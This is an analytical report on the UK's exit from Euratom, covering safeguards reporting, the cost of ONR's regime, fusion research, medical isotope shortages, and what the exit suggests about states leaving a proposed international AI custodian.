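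The 2023 review recommended abolishing this duty. The UK government argued that the duty had been meant for overseeing a new regime, and that the Chief Nuclear Inspector's annual report now covered similar information alongside ONR's other work. All the consultation respondents who answered the question supported the proposed removals. In April 2026 the government confirmed that it would make them all, and the duty ended when the amendments took effect in July.

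The change attracted little scrutiny. Neither of the parliamentary committees that examined the draft raised concerns, according to UK Parliament's *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit and Fees) (Amendment) Regulations 2026 Work package* (2026). Nobody mentioned the safeguards report in the Commons or Lords debates. Most respondents to the consultation were operators, who need a public report less than foreign governments or independent researchers do.

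Regulation 40 of *The Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019* still requires ONR to publish on its website details of withdrawals from safeguards and the year-end stocks of civil plutonium and uranium. The consultation draft left this duty unchanged. These figures show how much material the UK has declared, but not how often ONR checks it or what its inspectors find.

ONR could still publish a separate report, or include the same detail in the Chief Nuclear Inspector's report. If it does neither, outsiders will no longer be able to follow the number of inspections, the amber ratings or the unresolved differences with the IAEA's records. That would be a significant loss, because ONR's inspections have replaced most of the international ones. The figures for 2026, which ONR would normally publish in 2027, will be the first that it has no specific duty to report.

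## What the new regime cost and who paid

The government expected safeguards to cost the UK about £10.5 million a year once ONR took over, compared with about £4 million a year under Euratom. It also expected about £30 million in one-off costs. Taxpayers funded ONR's safeguards work until March 2022, and since then operators have paid most of the bill through fees. However, the government expected more than half of those fees to come from state-owned sites.

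### The cost of membership

Euratom's inspections were funded from the EU budget, so the UK never received a separate bill for them, and BEIS, the business department, had to estimate the British share. *Nuclear Safeguards Regulations* (2018), BEIS's final impact assessment for the new rules, put Euratom's safeguards spending at about £31 million a year. The UK had recently paid between 10.6% and 15.6% of the EU budget, so BEIS calculated the British share at £3.3 million to £4.9 million a year.

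Inspecting British sites cost Euratom about twice what the UK contributed towards safeguards, so other members were in effect paying for about half of the work. The sites took up about 26% of Euratom's inspectors' time, so BEIS attributed £8.1 million a year of the spending to the UK. The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which checks the quality of the government's impact assessments, asked BEIS to explain the gap between cost and contribution and why it would have continued. The gap probably arose because a country's budget contribution depends mainly on the size of its economy, while the inspection work depends on its nuclear plants, and the UK had Sellafield.

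### Setting up the regime

BEIS forecast that ONR would spend £27.6 million on preparations: £1.2 million in 2017–18, £8.9 million in 2018–19, £10 million in 2019–20 and £7.5 million in the last nine months of 2020. The money would pay for software and for recruiting and training a team of 30 to 35 people. BEIS did not publish separate sums for software and recruitment. The RPC's *Nuclear safeguards regulations* (2018), dated 15 November, asked for a breakdown, but the version of BEIS's forecast the minister signed 12 days later still gave only yearly totals.

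"Set-up" only loosely describes the last two sums, which total £17.5 million. From April 2019 they consisted mainly of inspectors' salaries and software running costs. Euratom was to continue inspecting British sites until the end of 2020, but BEIS thought this would save ONR almost nothing because ONR would still have to hire the same inspectors, who could train by shadowing Euratom's. The UK therefore planned to pay for its own inspectors for 21 months while still contributing to the cost of Euratom's.

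ONR's accounts allow a rough check on these forecasts. The fees table in the *Office for Nuclear Regulation Annual Report and Accounts 2020 to 2021* (2021) has no line for safeguards, because ONR could not yet charge operators for that work. In 2020–21, fees and charges covered £83.4 million of ONR's £93.3 million operating costs, leaving at most £9.9 million for safeguards and all other work without a fee. BEIS's forecast for the same 12 months also comes to about £9.9 million, after adding a quarter of the expected annual running cost for January to March 2021. In 2019–20 the equivalent ceiling was £9.3 million, below the £10 million forecast. ONR therefore seems to have kept within the forecast in both years, unless it treated some of the software as capital spending, which these figures exclude.

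The UK had other one-off costs. BEIS allowed £0.9 million for equipment to support reporting to the IAEA and IAEA inspections. BEIS did not include the cost of the Euratom equipment that the UK later agreed to buy under the Withdrawal Agreement, or of the officials who negotiated the new treaties.

### Why the forecast doubled

BEIS's impact assessment for the July 2018 consultation, also titled *Nuclear Safeguards Regulations* (2018), gave a central estimate of £32 million for the net cost. By November, BEIS had raised that estimate to £63 million. Both estimates measure the extra cost compared with staying under Euratom's safeguards.

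| Central estimates (2017 prices) | July 2018 | November 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| **One-off costs** | £12.7m | £29.8m |
| **Running costs per year** | £9.1m | £10.5m |
| **Saving on contributions to Euratom per year** | £5m | £4m |
| **Net cost over ten years** | £32m | £63m |
| **Range for the net cost** | £29m to £35m | £53m to £74m |

More than half of the increase came from set-up costs. In July, BEIS had not counted the full cost of keeping ONR's team through the transition period.

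Running costs rose partly because BEIS added £0.9 million a year for IAEA inspections, which Euratom's budget had previously covered. BEIS also dropped its July assumption that ONR would run safeguards for 5% less than Euratom. It had expected ONR to save money by sharing overheads with its safety and security work and because operators would have control plans, but by November ONR no longer expected the plans to save it any money. ONR (2017) had already warned that it could not identify efficiencies now that ministers wanted a regime as comprehensive as Euratom's.

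The ten-year total includes only about six and a quarter years with ONR in charge, because the period began in 2017. The extra running cost was £6.5 million a year (£10.5 million less the £4 million saved), or about £41 million over that time. Adding £30 million of one-off set-up costs gives about £70 million. The government discounts later costs, which reduces the total to £63 million. Ten full years under ONR would cost £65 million more than membership before discounting, even without the set-up costs.

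### The comparison with doing nothing

BEIS argued that the benefits of legislating would "heavily offset" these costs, but only compared with "doing nothing", which meant leaving Euratom without replacing its safeguards. The UK would then have been unable to trade nuclear material, and the power stations that supplied about a fifth of its electricity would have closed when their fuel ran out. In July, BEIS had assumed that the fuel would last 18 months. It did not put a monetary value on the damage.

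Almost any safeguards regime would look like good value against that outcome. The comparison shows that the UK needed new rules once it had left Euratom, but not whether leaving was worth the money. The RPC accepted the comparison as a justification for the regulations and agreed that the costs to business should be measured against the existing Euratom regime.

Ministers would have learned more from a comparison with a regime that met only the IAEA's requirements. BEIS had rejected this cheaper option in 2017, but the RPC still wanted a specific assessment of what the additional reports and inspections would cost and achieve. The final version did not provide one, so it did not show ministers how much more they would spend to keep the promise of equivalence with Euratom.

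### From taxpayers to operators

The government paid for the new regime for its first 15 months. DESNZ confirms that ONR began recovering most of its safeguards costs from operators on 1 April 2022. BEIS (2020) justified the change by citing Treasury rules that regulators should normally charge for their work. ONR already funded nearly all its safety and security regulation this way.

The government first planned to contribute about £0.8 million a year through the Department for Work and Pensions, ONR's sponsor, according to BEIS (2021). After hearing from the industry, it agreed to fund some activities itself, according to ONR's *Government response* (2021).

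BEIS's consultation *The Draft Nuclear Safeguards Fees Regulations 20XX* (2020) forecast that ONR's safeguards work would cost £123 million between April 2022 and March 2032. This appears much higher than the 2018 estimate because it includes future inflation and a 20% allowance for optimism, and does not subtract the saved contributions to Euratom. The forecast for the first year was £10.9 million. Without the allowance it would be about £9.1 million, slightly less than the £9.5 million a year that BEIS had forecast for ONR in 2018.

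| Operator | Forecast cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Sellafield (state-owned) | £59m |
| Dounreay (state-owned) | £9m |
| Magnox, which ran the oldest power stations (state-owned) | £6m |
| Capenhurst | £26m |
| EDF | £9m |
| Springfields | £9m |
| Small holders | £6m |
| **Total, after rounding** | **£123m** |

BEIS proposed to exempt the small holders, which would leave £117 million in fees. The three state-owned operators would pay £74 million of this, or 63%, so most of the money would move from one public budget to another. Fees were expected to save taxpayers only the remaining amount of about £44 million, an average of £4.4 million a year, which the other operators would pay.

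An operator's bill depends mainly on how much time ONR's staff spend working directly with that operator. ONR divides the cost of its support work and overheads among operators in the same proportions. For example, a plant that took up 10% of the direct time would also pay 10% of the overheads. A large operator can therefore save money by keeping its accounts in order and resolving queries quickly.

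The same system could discourage small laboratories from cooperating. BEIS feared that small holders would stay away from ONR's workshops if they had to pay for them, and that new holders might not make themselves known to the regulator. These holders accounted for only about 5% of the cost, so exempting them was a cheap way to avoid the problem.

BEIS expected about half the money to go on inspections and assessments, including help for IAEA inspectors, and about 40% on processing accounts. In 2018 it had assumed that ONR would inspect as much as Euratom had. But ONR has made far fewer on-site inspections, and the number almost halved between 2022 and 2025. BEIS had forecast that inspection and assessment costs would rise from £5.3 million in 2022–23 to £5.7 million in 2025–26. Because fees depend on staff time, operators should have paid less than forecast unless staff spent the time on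 other work. The government has to review the fees regulations before 1 April 2027, and DESNZ expects the costs to become clearer then.

### What operators spent themselves

Besides paying fees, operators have to employ people to keep accounts, write control plans and deal with inspectors. BEIS forecast that the new rules would cost businesses about £0.1 million a year more in total than Euratom's had. The largest item was writing the control plans, at about £590,000 across the industry. BEIS also estimated that reading the regulations would cost schools and hospitals £480,000. It did not know how many of them held nuclear material, so it assumed that all 8,900 did and that each would spend half a day reading.

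For its 2023 review, DESNZ also asked respondents what they had spent on implementing the regulations. Most of those that gave a figure reported spending between £400,000 and £900,000 each over two and a half years, or £160,000 to £360,000 a year. Even the bottom of that range is more than BEIS had forecast per year for all businesses in the country combined.

The annual comparison somewhat overstates BEIS's error, because BEIS spread the one-off costs over ten years but operators had to pay them at the start. BEIS's forecast for the nuclear industry's first two and a half years comes to about £0.85 million, made up of £650,000 in one-off costs plus £80,000 a year. Two operators with costs near the bottom of the reported range would together have spent nearly that much.

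DESNZ cautioned that some answers might include ONR's fees, which the forecast had left out. Fees applied for about half of the period. On BEIS's figures, 15 months of fees would have been about £1 million for EDF and more than £6 million for Sellafield, so an answer from either that included its fees in full would have exceeded the range most operators gave. Magnox's fees, at roughly £0.7 million, would have fitted within it. Fees therefore probably do not explain most of the gap, although DESNZ did not identify the respondents and the actual charges may have been lower than forecast.

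Operators may also have counted work they already did for Euratom, whereas BEIS had counted only the additional cost. Even so, BEIS's forecast was probably much too low. DESNZ accepted only that businesses might pay more than the £1.3 million forecast for the whole ten years.

The operators were partly responsible for the error. BEIS had based its forecast on figures from companies that accounted for about 80% of British safeguards activity, and had checked them with the industry during the consultation. The companies may not have foreseen how much detail ONR would want in the control plans. By 2023 some respondents had taken money from other programmes to meet the new duties, and none identified a specific economic benefit from the regulations.

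The changes of July 2026 added to these costs. In the Lords debate that June, the opposition spokesman Lord Moynihan put the cost to business at about £200,000 to £300,000, according to Westminster Brief, but did not say whether this was a one-off or annual cost. Earl Russell thought the official costs looked low, given the new 30-year rule on records. The amendments also let ONR charge for its new tasks, and the minister expected the extra fees to be "minimal".

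## Fusion research and medical isotopes

Fusion research and medical isotopes lay outside the safeguards system, but they dominated much of the 2017 public argument about leaving Euratom. British fusion researchers and companies lost their place in the European programme, although the government has since spent heavily on fusion at home. Hospitals have had several isotope shortages since the exit, mainly because of reactor faults and closed British laboratories. They had similar shortages while the UK was a member.

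### What Euratom paid for

Fusion releases energy by joining light atoms, usually forms of hydrogen. Most large experiments use a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped vessel in which magnets confine a superheated gas. Europe's shared tokamak, the Joint European Torus (JET), was at Culham in Oxfordshire. The UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), a public body, operated it for researchers from across Europe. Euratom's research programme paid most of the running costs, so other members helped fund the machine and its skilled workforce.

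The UK also took part in ITER, a much larger tokamak under construction in southern France, through Euratom rather than as a separate member. ITER's members are the EU, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States, and each supplies parts of the machine. British companies could compete for contracts from Fusion for Energy, the agency that manages the European contribution, and worked on the robotic systems that will maintain the reactor.

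### The association that never took effect

British and EU negotiators had planned to preserve this cooperation. A draft protocol of December 2020 would have let the UK associate with both Euratom's research programme and Fusion for Energy, according to the Financial Times' *EU rebuffs UK attempt to continue collaborating on nuclear fusion experiment*. The UK would have paid to take part without rejoining Euratom.

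The EU then delayed British entry to its research programmes during a dispute over trade rules for Northern Ireland. Meanwhile, British companies could not bid for ITER contracts. A temporary arrangement kept British staff on the project, but ITER's council had to approve their contract renewals, according to Science|Business' *UK mulls associate membership of ITER fusion project after ditching full participation* (2023).

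By 2023 the government had worked with UKAEA on an expanded domestic programme as an alternative in case the UK and EU could not agree "fair and appropriate terms", as World Nuclear News' *UK and EU continue talks over Euratom* reported. On 7 September 2023 it announced that the UK would rejoin Horizon Europe, the EU's general research programme, but not Euratom's research programme. In a written statement to MPs, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2023), the government promised up to £650 million for fusion by 2027, subject to business cases. This was on top of £126 million announced in November 2022, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The new money would fund fuel research facilities, training and international projects.

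JET ran for almost three years after the UK left Euratom. It carried out its last experiment in December 2023, and UKAEA will now decommission it. After 40 years of operation, and with ITER due to take over much of its work, JET probably would have closed soon anyway. However, its closure meant that the UK lost Europe's shared fusion machine just as it was losing access to ITER, its successor.

In 2024 the UK asked to continue with ITER as an outside partner, as Australia does. The EU refused unless the UK also joined Euratom's research programme, and one official warned against "cherry picking". The Financial Times noted that Australia has a cooperation agreement with Euratom. The UK had also signed one, in December 2020, so the EU was asking more of a former member than of Australia. Dozens of British scientists had ITER contracts ending that August, and people familiar with the talks said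 ITER could not extend them.

At an event celebrating JET's achievements, Elena Righi, the EU's head of Euratom research, appeared to invite the UK to rejoin ITER, according to Kowatek's *UK spurns European invitation to join ITER nuclear fusion project*. The UK government declined, saying private investment offered a cheaper and more efficient route to commercial reactors.

British organisations can still take part in Euratom-funded research projects, but only as partners that receive no Euratom money, according to *Important Update for UK Applicants to Euratom Call "HORIZON-EURATOM-2023-NRT-01"* by UKRO, which advises British universities on European research funding.

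### Whether staying out made sense

The government's case depended heavily on the time already lost. Nick Walkden, UK director of the Fusion Industry Association, told Science|Business that many valuable contracts had been awarded during three years when British companies could not compete. ITER had already ordered most of its components, so if the UK had rejoined in 2023, it would have helped pay for construction after the main orders had gone elsewhere. ITER was also far behind schedule, and private fusion companies were promising results just as soon, though some experts doubted those promises.

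A domestic programme could direct the money to British laboratories and companies. Research Professional News' *Withdrawal from EU's Euratom nuclear programme enables UK to 'almost double' fusion* reports that it would let the UK "almost double" its fusion research budget. The government said it was following the sector's preference, and the Fusion Industry Association's *Statement of support for the UK Government's new fusion development and commercialisation* (2023) welcomed the plan. The association represents private companies, some of which could expect to benefit from the money, so its support is weak evidence that the choice was best for research.

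Sir Ian Chapman, the head of UKAEA, welcomed the certainty but was less happy about losing ITER. He said there was "a huge amount that we would benefit from being in ITER" (ITER, 2023). Full members automatically receive all of ITER's intellectual property, while an outside partner has to negotiate access project by project and has no vote. Even Walkden called ITER a "firestarter" for the fusion industry because building it had taught companies skills that private projects now use.

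The published sums show that the government was not trying to save money:

| Sum | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| More than €150m (about £130m) | 2021–25 | Financial Times estimate of the British share of Fusion for Energy's budget, before discounts |
| Up to £650m | To 2027 | Domestic programme instead of association |
| Over £2.5bn | Five years, announced in June 2025 | British government investment in fusion |
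| €222m | 2026–27 | Euratom's research work programme, including fission |

The first figure may be too low. The Financial Times based it on a budget of €1.4 billion for 2021 to 2025. Those are the years of Euratom's research programme, while Fusion for Energy is funded from the EU budget for 2021 to 2027, so the newspaper may have mistaken the programme's budget for Fusion for Energy's. If so, associating with both would have cost considerably more than €150 million.

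Walkden thought the decision "might have been very different" if British companies had been able to bid for ITER contracts while the UK was outside Euratom. This suggests that staying out in 2023 was a reasonable response to a loss that the exit and the stalled association had already caused. It does not show that membership had been poor value. The £2.5 billion is not a benefit of leaving, because the UK could have spent more on fusion at home as a Euratom member.

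### Fusion agreements in 2026

The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *UK and US fusion strike partnership to accelerate clean energy* (2026) announced two agreements with the United States, to be signed at a London summit on 14 September 2026. One was a joint statement promising closer cooperation on fusion regulation. The other was a supercomputing partnership between UKAEA and the US Department of Energy's Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory.

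The supercomputing text only declares an intent to explore linking the two laboratories' computers, according to World Nuclear News' *UK, USA enhance cooperation on fusion energy* (2026). The British computer, SUNRISE, has £45 million in government funding, and its American counterpart cost $13 million. If the link goes ahead, researchers will train the same AI models on data from two compact tokamaks of similar design, one in Oxfordshire and one in New Jersey. The results could help UKAEA design STEP, the prototype fusion power plant the government plans to build in Nottinghamshire.

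This research could be useful, but it does not replace access to ITER's contracts or intellectual property. UKAEA's Joe Milnes also said that the partnership built on a long history of transatlantic cooperation, much of which took place while the UK was in Euratom.

There has been less sign of movement with the EU. At their summit on 20 November 2026, the UK and the EU reaffirmed their existing agreements in the Council of the EU's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026). Gu and Yang's (2026) summary for Chinese state television, *英欧峰会发表联合声明 宣布深化贸易能源和安全合作*, does not mention Euratom or fusion. Its energy item is about British participation in the EU's electricity market, on which negotiators hope to finish talks in 2027.

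### Why hospitals cannot store molybdenum-99

Doctors use technetium-99m, a radioactive isotope, to make organs and tumours visible on a scan. It is used in an estimated 80% to 90% of procedures that involve medical isotopes. Half of any quantity decays within six hours, so hospitals cannot import it directly. Instead, they use molybdenum-99, which decays into technetium-99m inside a shielded container called a generator. Staff draw off the technetium as it forms.

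Molybdenum-99 has a half-life of 66 hours. The fraction left after t hours is

(1/2)^(t/66)

which gives the following results:

| Time | Molybdenum-99 left |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | 78% |
| 66 hours | 50% |
| 7 days | 17% |
| 28 days | Less than 0.1% |

A generator can supply a hospital for about a week, according to IPEM, a professional body for medical physicists and engineers. A month's reserve would be almost useless by the end of the month. A delivery that arrives a day late has lost 22% of its molybdenum, so the hospital must either treat fewer patients or order a stronger generator to begin with.

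The UK makes no molybdenum-99. About 95% of the world's supply comes from splitting enriched uranium in a small number of ageing research reactors, according to *Production scheme for diagnostic-therapeutic radioisotopes by accelerator neutrons*. A processing plant then extracts and purifies the molybdenum, and a manufacturer loads it into generators. A fault at any of these stages can disrupt supplies to hospitals within days.

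Some isotopes are less exposed. Hospitals use fluorine-18 in most PET scans, but its half-life is about two hours, so producers normally make it within 60 miles of the patient. IPEM expected a hard Brexit to affect this supply only in Northern Ireland.

### Euratom's part in isotope supply

Euratom's safeguards did not cover molybdenum-99 or technetium-99m, which cannot sustain a nuclear chain reaction and so cannot be used to make a nuclear weapon. The UK government's *Euratom Exit Factsheet Medical Radioisotopes* (2018) explains that they are not special fissile material and that the Euratom Supply Agency did not have to approve their sale. The enriched uranium used to produce molybdenum-99 is special fissile material, but this affected the foreign reactors, not the British hospitals buying technetium generators.

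Euratom did help the supply of medical isotopes in other ways. Its common market let them move between members without customs duties or quotas. After shortages in 2008–10, the European Commission set up an observatory on isotope supply in 2012. Its main practical task was to coordinate reactor shutdowns so that European production never stopped entirely. The House of Commons European Scrutiny Committee described this work in a January 2018 report and asked ministers how they would replace it. The report is reproduced in Lowry (2018), *Nuclear red herring thrown into Euratom Exit debate by desperate nuclear sector*.

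Coordination mattered because Europe depended heavily on one reactor, the High Flux Reactor at Petten in the Netherlands. According to the committee, it supplied isotopes for more than 60% of Europe's ten million scans and other diagnostic procedures a year.

### The warnings of 2017

In February 2017 Fiona Rayment, a director of the government-owned National Nuclear Laboratory, said that isotope imports "would not be possible without new regulatory agreements" after the UK left Euratom. The Royal College of Radiologists was "seriously concerned" about access and prices. In July Martin McKee, a public health professor, argued in the BMJ that leaving would put patients at risk (Medical Xpress, *Leaving Europe's nuclear regulator will put patients at risk, warns expert*, 2017).

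Ministers replied that Euratom placed no restrictions on exporting medical isotopes to countries outside the EU. They were right, and Rayment's warning was wrong if she meant that imports would become unlawful. But the energy minister, Richard Harrington, also assured MPs that leaving Euratom would not have any effect on the UK's ability to import isotopes, although he had no figures for how much of the UK's molybdenum came from the EU.

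By November, doctors' organisations were asking whether new customs checks would delay deliveries of isotopes. Those checks would result from leaving the EU's single market and customs union. If the UK had left both but stayed in Euratom, the treaty would still have ruled out duties and quotas on isotopes, but lorries carrying them could have been delayed in queues at Dover.

David Lowry, a critic of the nuclear industry, called the isotope issue a "red herring" that the industry had raised to protect its Euratom research subsidies. His scepticism about the legal argument was justified, but doctors had their own reasons to worry about transport, because the supply of a product that loses a fifth of its strength in a day was always vulnerable to border delays.

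### Delays in transport

Suppliers prepared to fly isotopes to the UK to avoid the Channel ports. In March 2019 the generator manufacturer Curium warned customers that this would delay every delivery by 24 hours, so a generator shipped on a Monday would reach the hospital on Wednesday morning (*Information surrounding deliveries after Brexit*, 2019). The Society of Radiographers' *Radioisotope supply plans in case of no-deal Brexit* (2019), published that November, also warned of higher costs.

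Suppliers switched from road to air even though the UK and the EU agreed a trade deal. Jilly Croasdale, head of radiopharmacy at Sandwell and West Birmingham Hospitals NHS Trust, said that suitable flights had been hard to arrange and that there had been some delays. She called the situation "not ideal" but "manageable". The switch caused disruption that Harrington's assurance had left out, though it was much milder than the warnings suggested.

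Ireland also had to change its delivery route for medical isotopes because of Brexit, although it remained in the EU and Euratom. Its cancer programme reported no service disruption in the first half of 2021 but expected extra costs, according to the Medical Independent (2021). This suggests that the difficulty lay in transport across the new border rather than in Euratom membership.

### What caused the shortages

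The larger shortages had other causes:

| Period | Main cause | Effect on British hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–10 | Repeated reactor shutdowns | In September 2008, less than half the expected supply |
| 2019 | Closure of one large British radiopharmacy | Technetium shortage |
| October–December 2023 | Closure of several British radiopharmacies | Some departments without technetium for days at a time |
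| October–November 2024 | Reactors offline in several countries | Non-urgent tests postponed |

Medical Xpress (2008) reported that all three of Europe's isotope-producing reactors were shut for maintenance in September 2008. The UK was a Euratom member at the time, but membership did not protect British patients.

Radiopharmacies are the laboratories that turn technetium into injections for patients. In December 2023 Croasdale, by then president of the British Nuclear Medicine Society, blamed the shortage on laboratory closures, some of them at sites meant to provide backup supplies. She wrote in *BNMS President's blog*, published by Oxley (2023), that it had nothing to do with reactors or imports. The country had little spare capacity because of ageing buildings and too few trained staff.

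The 2024 radioisotope shortage began abroad, when engineers found that a deformed pipe at Petten needed immediate repair (AuntMinnieEurope, 2024). All three reactors that supplied Curium were soon offline, and the health department issued a national alert on 25 October, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Government advises chief pharmacists to coordinate aid between trusts amid radioisotope shortage* (2024). The shortage affected all of Europe, including Euratom member states.

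British purchasing made the shortage worse. Curium had a much larger market share than GE Healthcare, whose supplies were unaffected, and many areas had no GE generators. Hospitals shared what they had and postponed less urgent patients. In another post published by Oxley (2024) in *BNMS President's blog*, Croasdale reported that waiting times for the more urgent tests did not rise. Buying from both companies would have left each region less exposed, whether or not the UK was in Euratom.

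In *Cancer care hit by 'perfect storm' of NHS shortages* (Independent, September 2024), Rebecca Thomas listed slower imports from the EU among the causes of delayed scans, alongside underfunding and closed laboratories. She also wrote that the UK had faced similar shortages after Brexit. She did not say how many scans import delays had affected, and Croasdale, whom she interviewed, blamed a recent shortage on the closure of two large laboratories. Slower transport may have made hospitals more vulnerable to other supply failures, but there is little evidence that it caused a national shortage by itself.

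The UK could reduce its dependence on foreign reactors by building its own. RUSI's *How Will Britain's Potential Withdrawal from the Euratom Treaty Affect the Supply* estimated that this would take ten years and cost between £240 million and £400 million. Croasdale supported considering a domestic reactor, but noted that the UK would also need facilities to process the molybdenum and make the generators. It would still need foreign suppliers whenever its reactor was shut for maintenance.

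## What the case suggests about leaving a shared AI custodian

Several researchers have proposed that states place their most dangerous AI models, or the computing power needed to train them, under one international body. Like Euratom, it would be a custodian, holding title to dangerous items or controlling them on behalf of several states. No state has left an AI custodian, so anything the British exit suggests about leaving one is inference, even though the exit itself is well documented.

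A custodian could hold a model's weights, a computer file of the billions of numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. It could also hold hardware, the specialised chips on which companies train and run models, which are housed by the thousand in data centres. The proposals measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that the chips perform.

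### What the proposals provide for

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed the purest form of custody. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at nearly all economically useful work. The consortium would be the only institution allowed to train the most advanced models, and its members would ban training runs above about 10²⁴ FLOP everywhere else. It would work in one high-security facility in a neutral country such as Singapore, or possibly in a network of fewer than ten laboratories. Members would share the benefits, but the proposal does not specify who would own the models or what would happen if a member left.

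In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the research organisation Forethought prefers the model of Intelsat, an intergovernmental organisation from the 1960s that built the first global satellite communications network. Intelsat owned and managed the satellites, while its members invested the capital and could own their ground stations. The study leaves the enforcement of members' commitments to future work and does not discuss withdrawal.

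Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI", which would own the models it developed. Half of its computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding members, which would include the UK, Japan and the Netherlands. The US would have 52% of the votes. The treaty has no withdrawal clause and would be interim, with a permanent arrangement to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner.

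*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed exit terms. The paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes an agreement led by the US and China to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task, until it is safe to do so. Companies could keep their chips, but any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection, and each member would update its register of clusters at least every 90 days.

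A member could leave the MIRI agreement on 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. During those months it would have to send its chip clusters and chipmaking equipment to a place abroad that the US and China had approved, or disable them permanently. The remaining members could still take military action against it after it left if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

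| | Hausenloy and colleagues | Forethought, 2026 draft | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the body controls** | The only advanced models and the facility that trains them | Models and data centres | Inspection and permitted use of chips |
| **Owner** | Not specified | The body owns the models | Existing owners keep their chips |
| **Location** | One neutral country, such as Singapore | Half in the US, half in other founding members | Declared facilities in each member state |
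| **Withdrawal** | No provision | No provision | 12 months' notice, with chips removed or disabled |

The MIRI draft's exit terms are almost the reverse of Britain's. Article 83 of the Withdrawal Agreement gave the users title to their plutonium and left it where it was, whereas the MIRI draft would take the hardware away from a departing state, whoever owned it.

### What exists in late 2026

No international body is known to hold several states' most dangerous models or the chips needed to train them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes efforts towards an agreement as still at a very early stage.

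Governments have been founding or proposing bodies for purposes other than custody. In July 2026, 29 countries signed a treaty to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). No member is known to have placed models or chips in its custody.

*The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, Wall Street Journal, 2026) reported in September that the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, had proposed a "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. The leaders of Norway and Finland suggested a global supervisory regime. Both ideas sound closer to a standard-setter or an inspectorate than to a custodian. The leaders who proposed them saw the US, the most advanced AI power, as reluctant to address the risks.

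The United Nations has an AI forum open to every country. But governments and companies still disagree about the risks, the necessary safeguards and who should set them, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

### Whether a member could leave at all

If the treaty creating a shared AI custodian had no exit clause, its members would not automatically be free to leave. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, a state cannot withdraw from a treaty without an exit clause unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Helfer calls this a presumption against withdrawal in *Exiting Custom* (2010). Exit clauses are pervasive, as Helfer noted in *Exiting Treaties* (2005), so a custodian without one would be unusual.

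A state that wanted to leave MAGIC or the Intelsat for AGI would have a difficult legal case. Both depend on nobody developing the most advanced AI outside them, so an implied right to leave would be hard to argue for. The state could ask all the other members to consent, or claim that circumstances had fundamentally changed. Finke thinks this claim might succeed if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. Lawyers argued for months about how the UK could leave Euratom even though its treaty had an exit clause, so a treaty without one would invite a worse dispute.

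States occasionally leave international organisations. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals from 1914 to 2022, or three to four a year, and treats withdrawal mainly as a bargaining tactic. By some calculations, states follow through on only about 10% of their threats to leave, and about half of those that leave later return. Countries whose power is declining are more likely to leave because they expect their bargaining position to worsen.

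An AI custodian might have the opposite problem. A member that expected to gain a decisive lead would have the strongest reason to leave, and Forethought's proposal includes safeguards against the US seizing the data centres once the project has produced AGI. The high rate at which departing states return is also less reassuring for AI, because a state that came back after three years could not undo the release of a dangerous model it had built in the meantime.

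### Location and legal title

The British exit suggests that the location of dangerous material matters more than legal title when a member leaves. Euratom's title ended overnight, but the plutonium stayed at Sellafield, where Euratom would struggle to use its few remaining rights without British help. If AI is similar, the founders of a custodian should worry more about which country the data centres are in than about who owns the models.

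A single facility would make the effect of leaving very uneven among members. If a MAGIC were based in Singapore, Japan would leave with little more than its scientists' knowledge, while Singapore would leave with every model and chip on its territory. The founders' choice of host would therefore determine which member could gain most from leaving.

Intelsat never faced this difficulty with its satellites because they were in orbit, outside any member's territory. A departing member could have kept only its ground stations. Intelsat is therefore a poor guide on this point for a data centre, which has to be in some country.

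The best reason to doubt that location would decide the matter is that AI hardware, unlike plutonium, could be switched off remotely. Forethought proposes kill switches that the leaders of every founding member could use. It would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that reading them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. With nine founders, the US would need at least five others. A departing host could then control the building but be unable to use the models inside.

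These safeguards are less secure than they sound. They appear in Forethought's proposal but not in its draft treaty, and Forethought recommends the encryption only "if technically feasible". Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that ideal on-chip controls, able to resist a capable state trying to avoid detection, would take two to five years to develop. Operators also normally have to decrypt a model to run it, so a host that seized the machines while they were running might capture usable weights.

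The British case is also a weak test of what happens when a custodian that owns nuclear material and the country where it is located disagree, because both sides agreed to end Euratom's title. The exit shows that a custodian can give up title easily, but not who would win if the custodian refused.

### Inspectors who stay behind

The IAEA stayed in the UK after Euratom's inspectors left, which suggests that an AI custodian should not also be the only inspector. If it were, a state could escape both custody and inspection by leaving one organisation. A separate inspection treaty would remain in force after the state left the custodian.

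The MIRI draft puts both functions in one agreement, so a state that left would no longer have to admit the agreement's inspectors. Scher and colleagues expect governments to divide the work among several treaties in practice, as they did for nuclear weapons.

But an outer layer of inspection also needs the departing state's consent, and the UK could withdraw its consent to IAEA inspections. The MIRI draft therefore also relies on methods that work without consent, including satellites, electronic surveillance and whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum.

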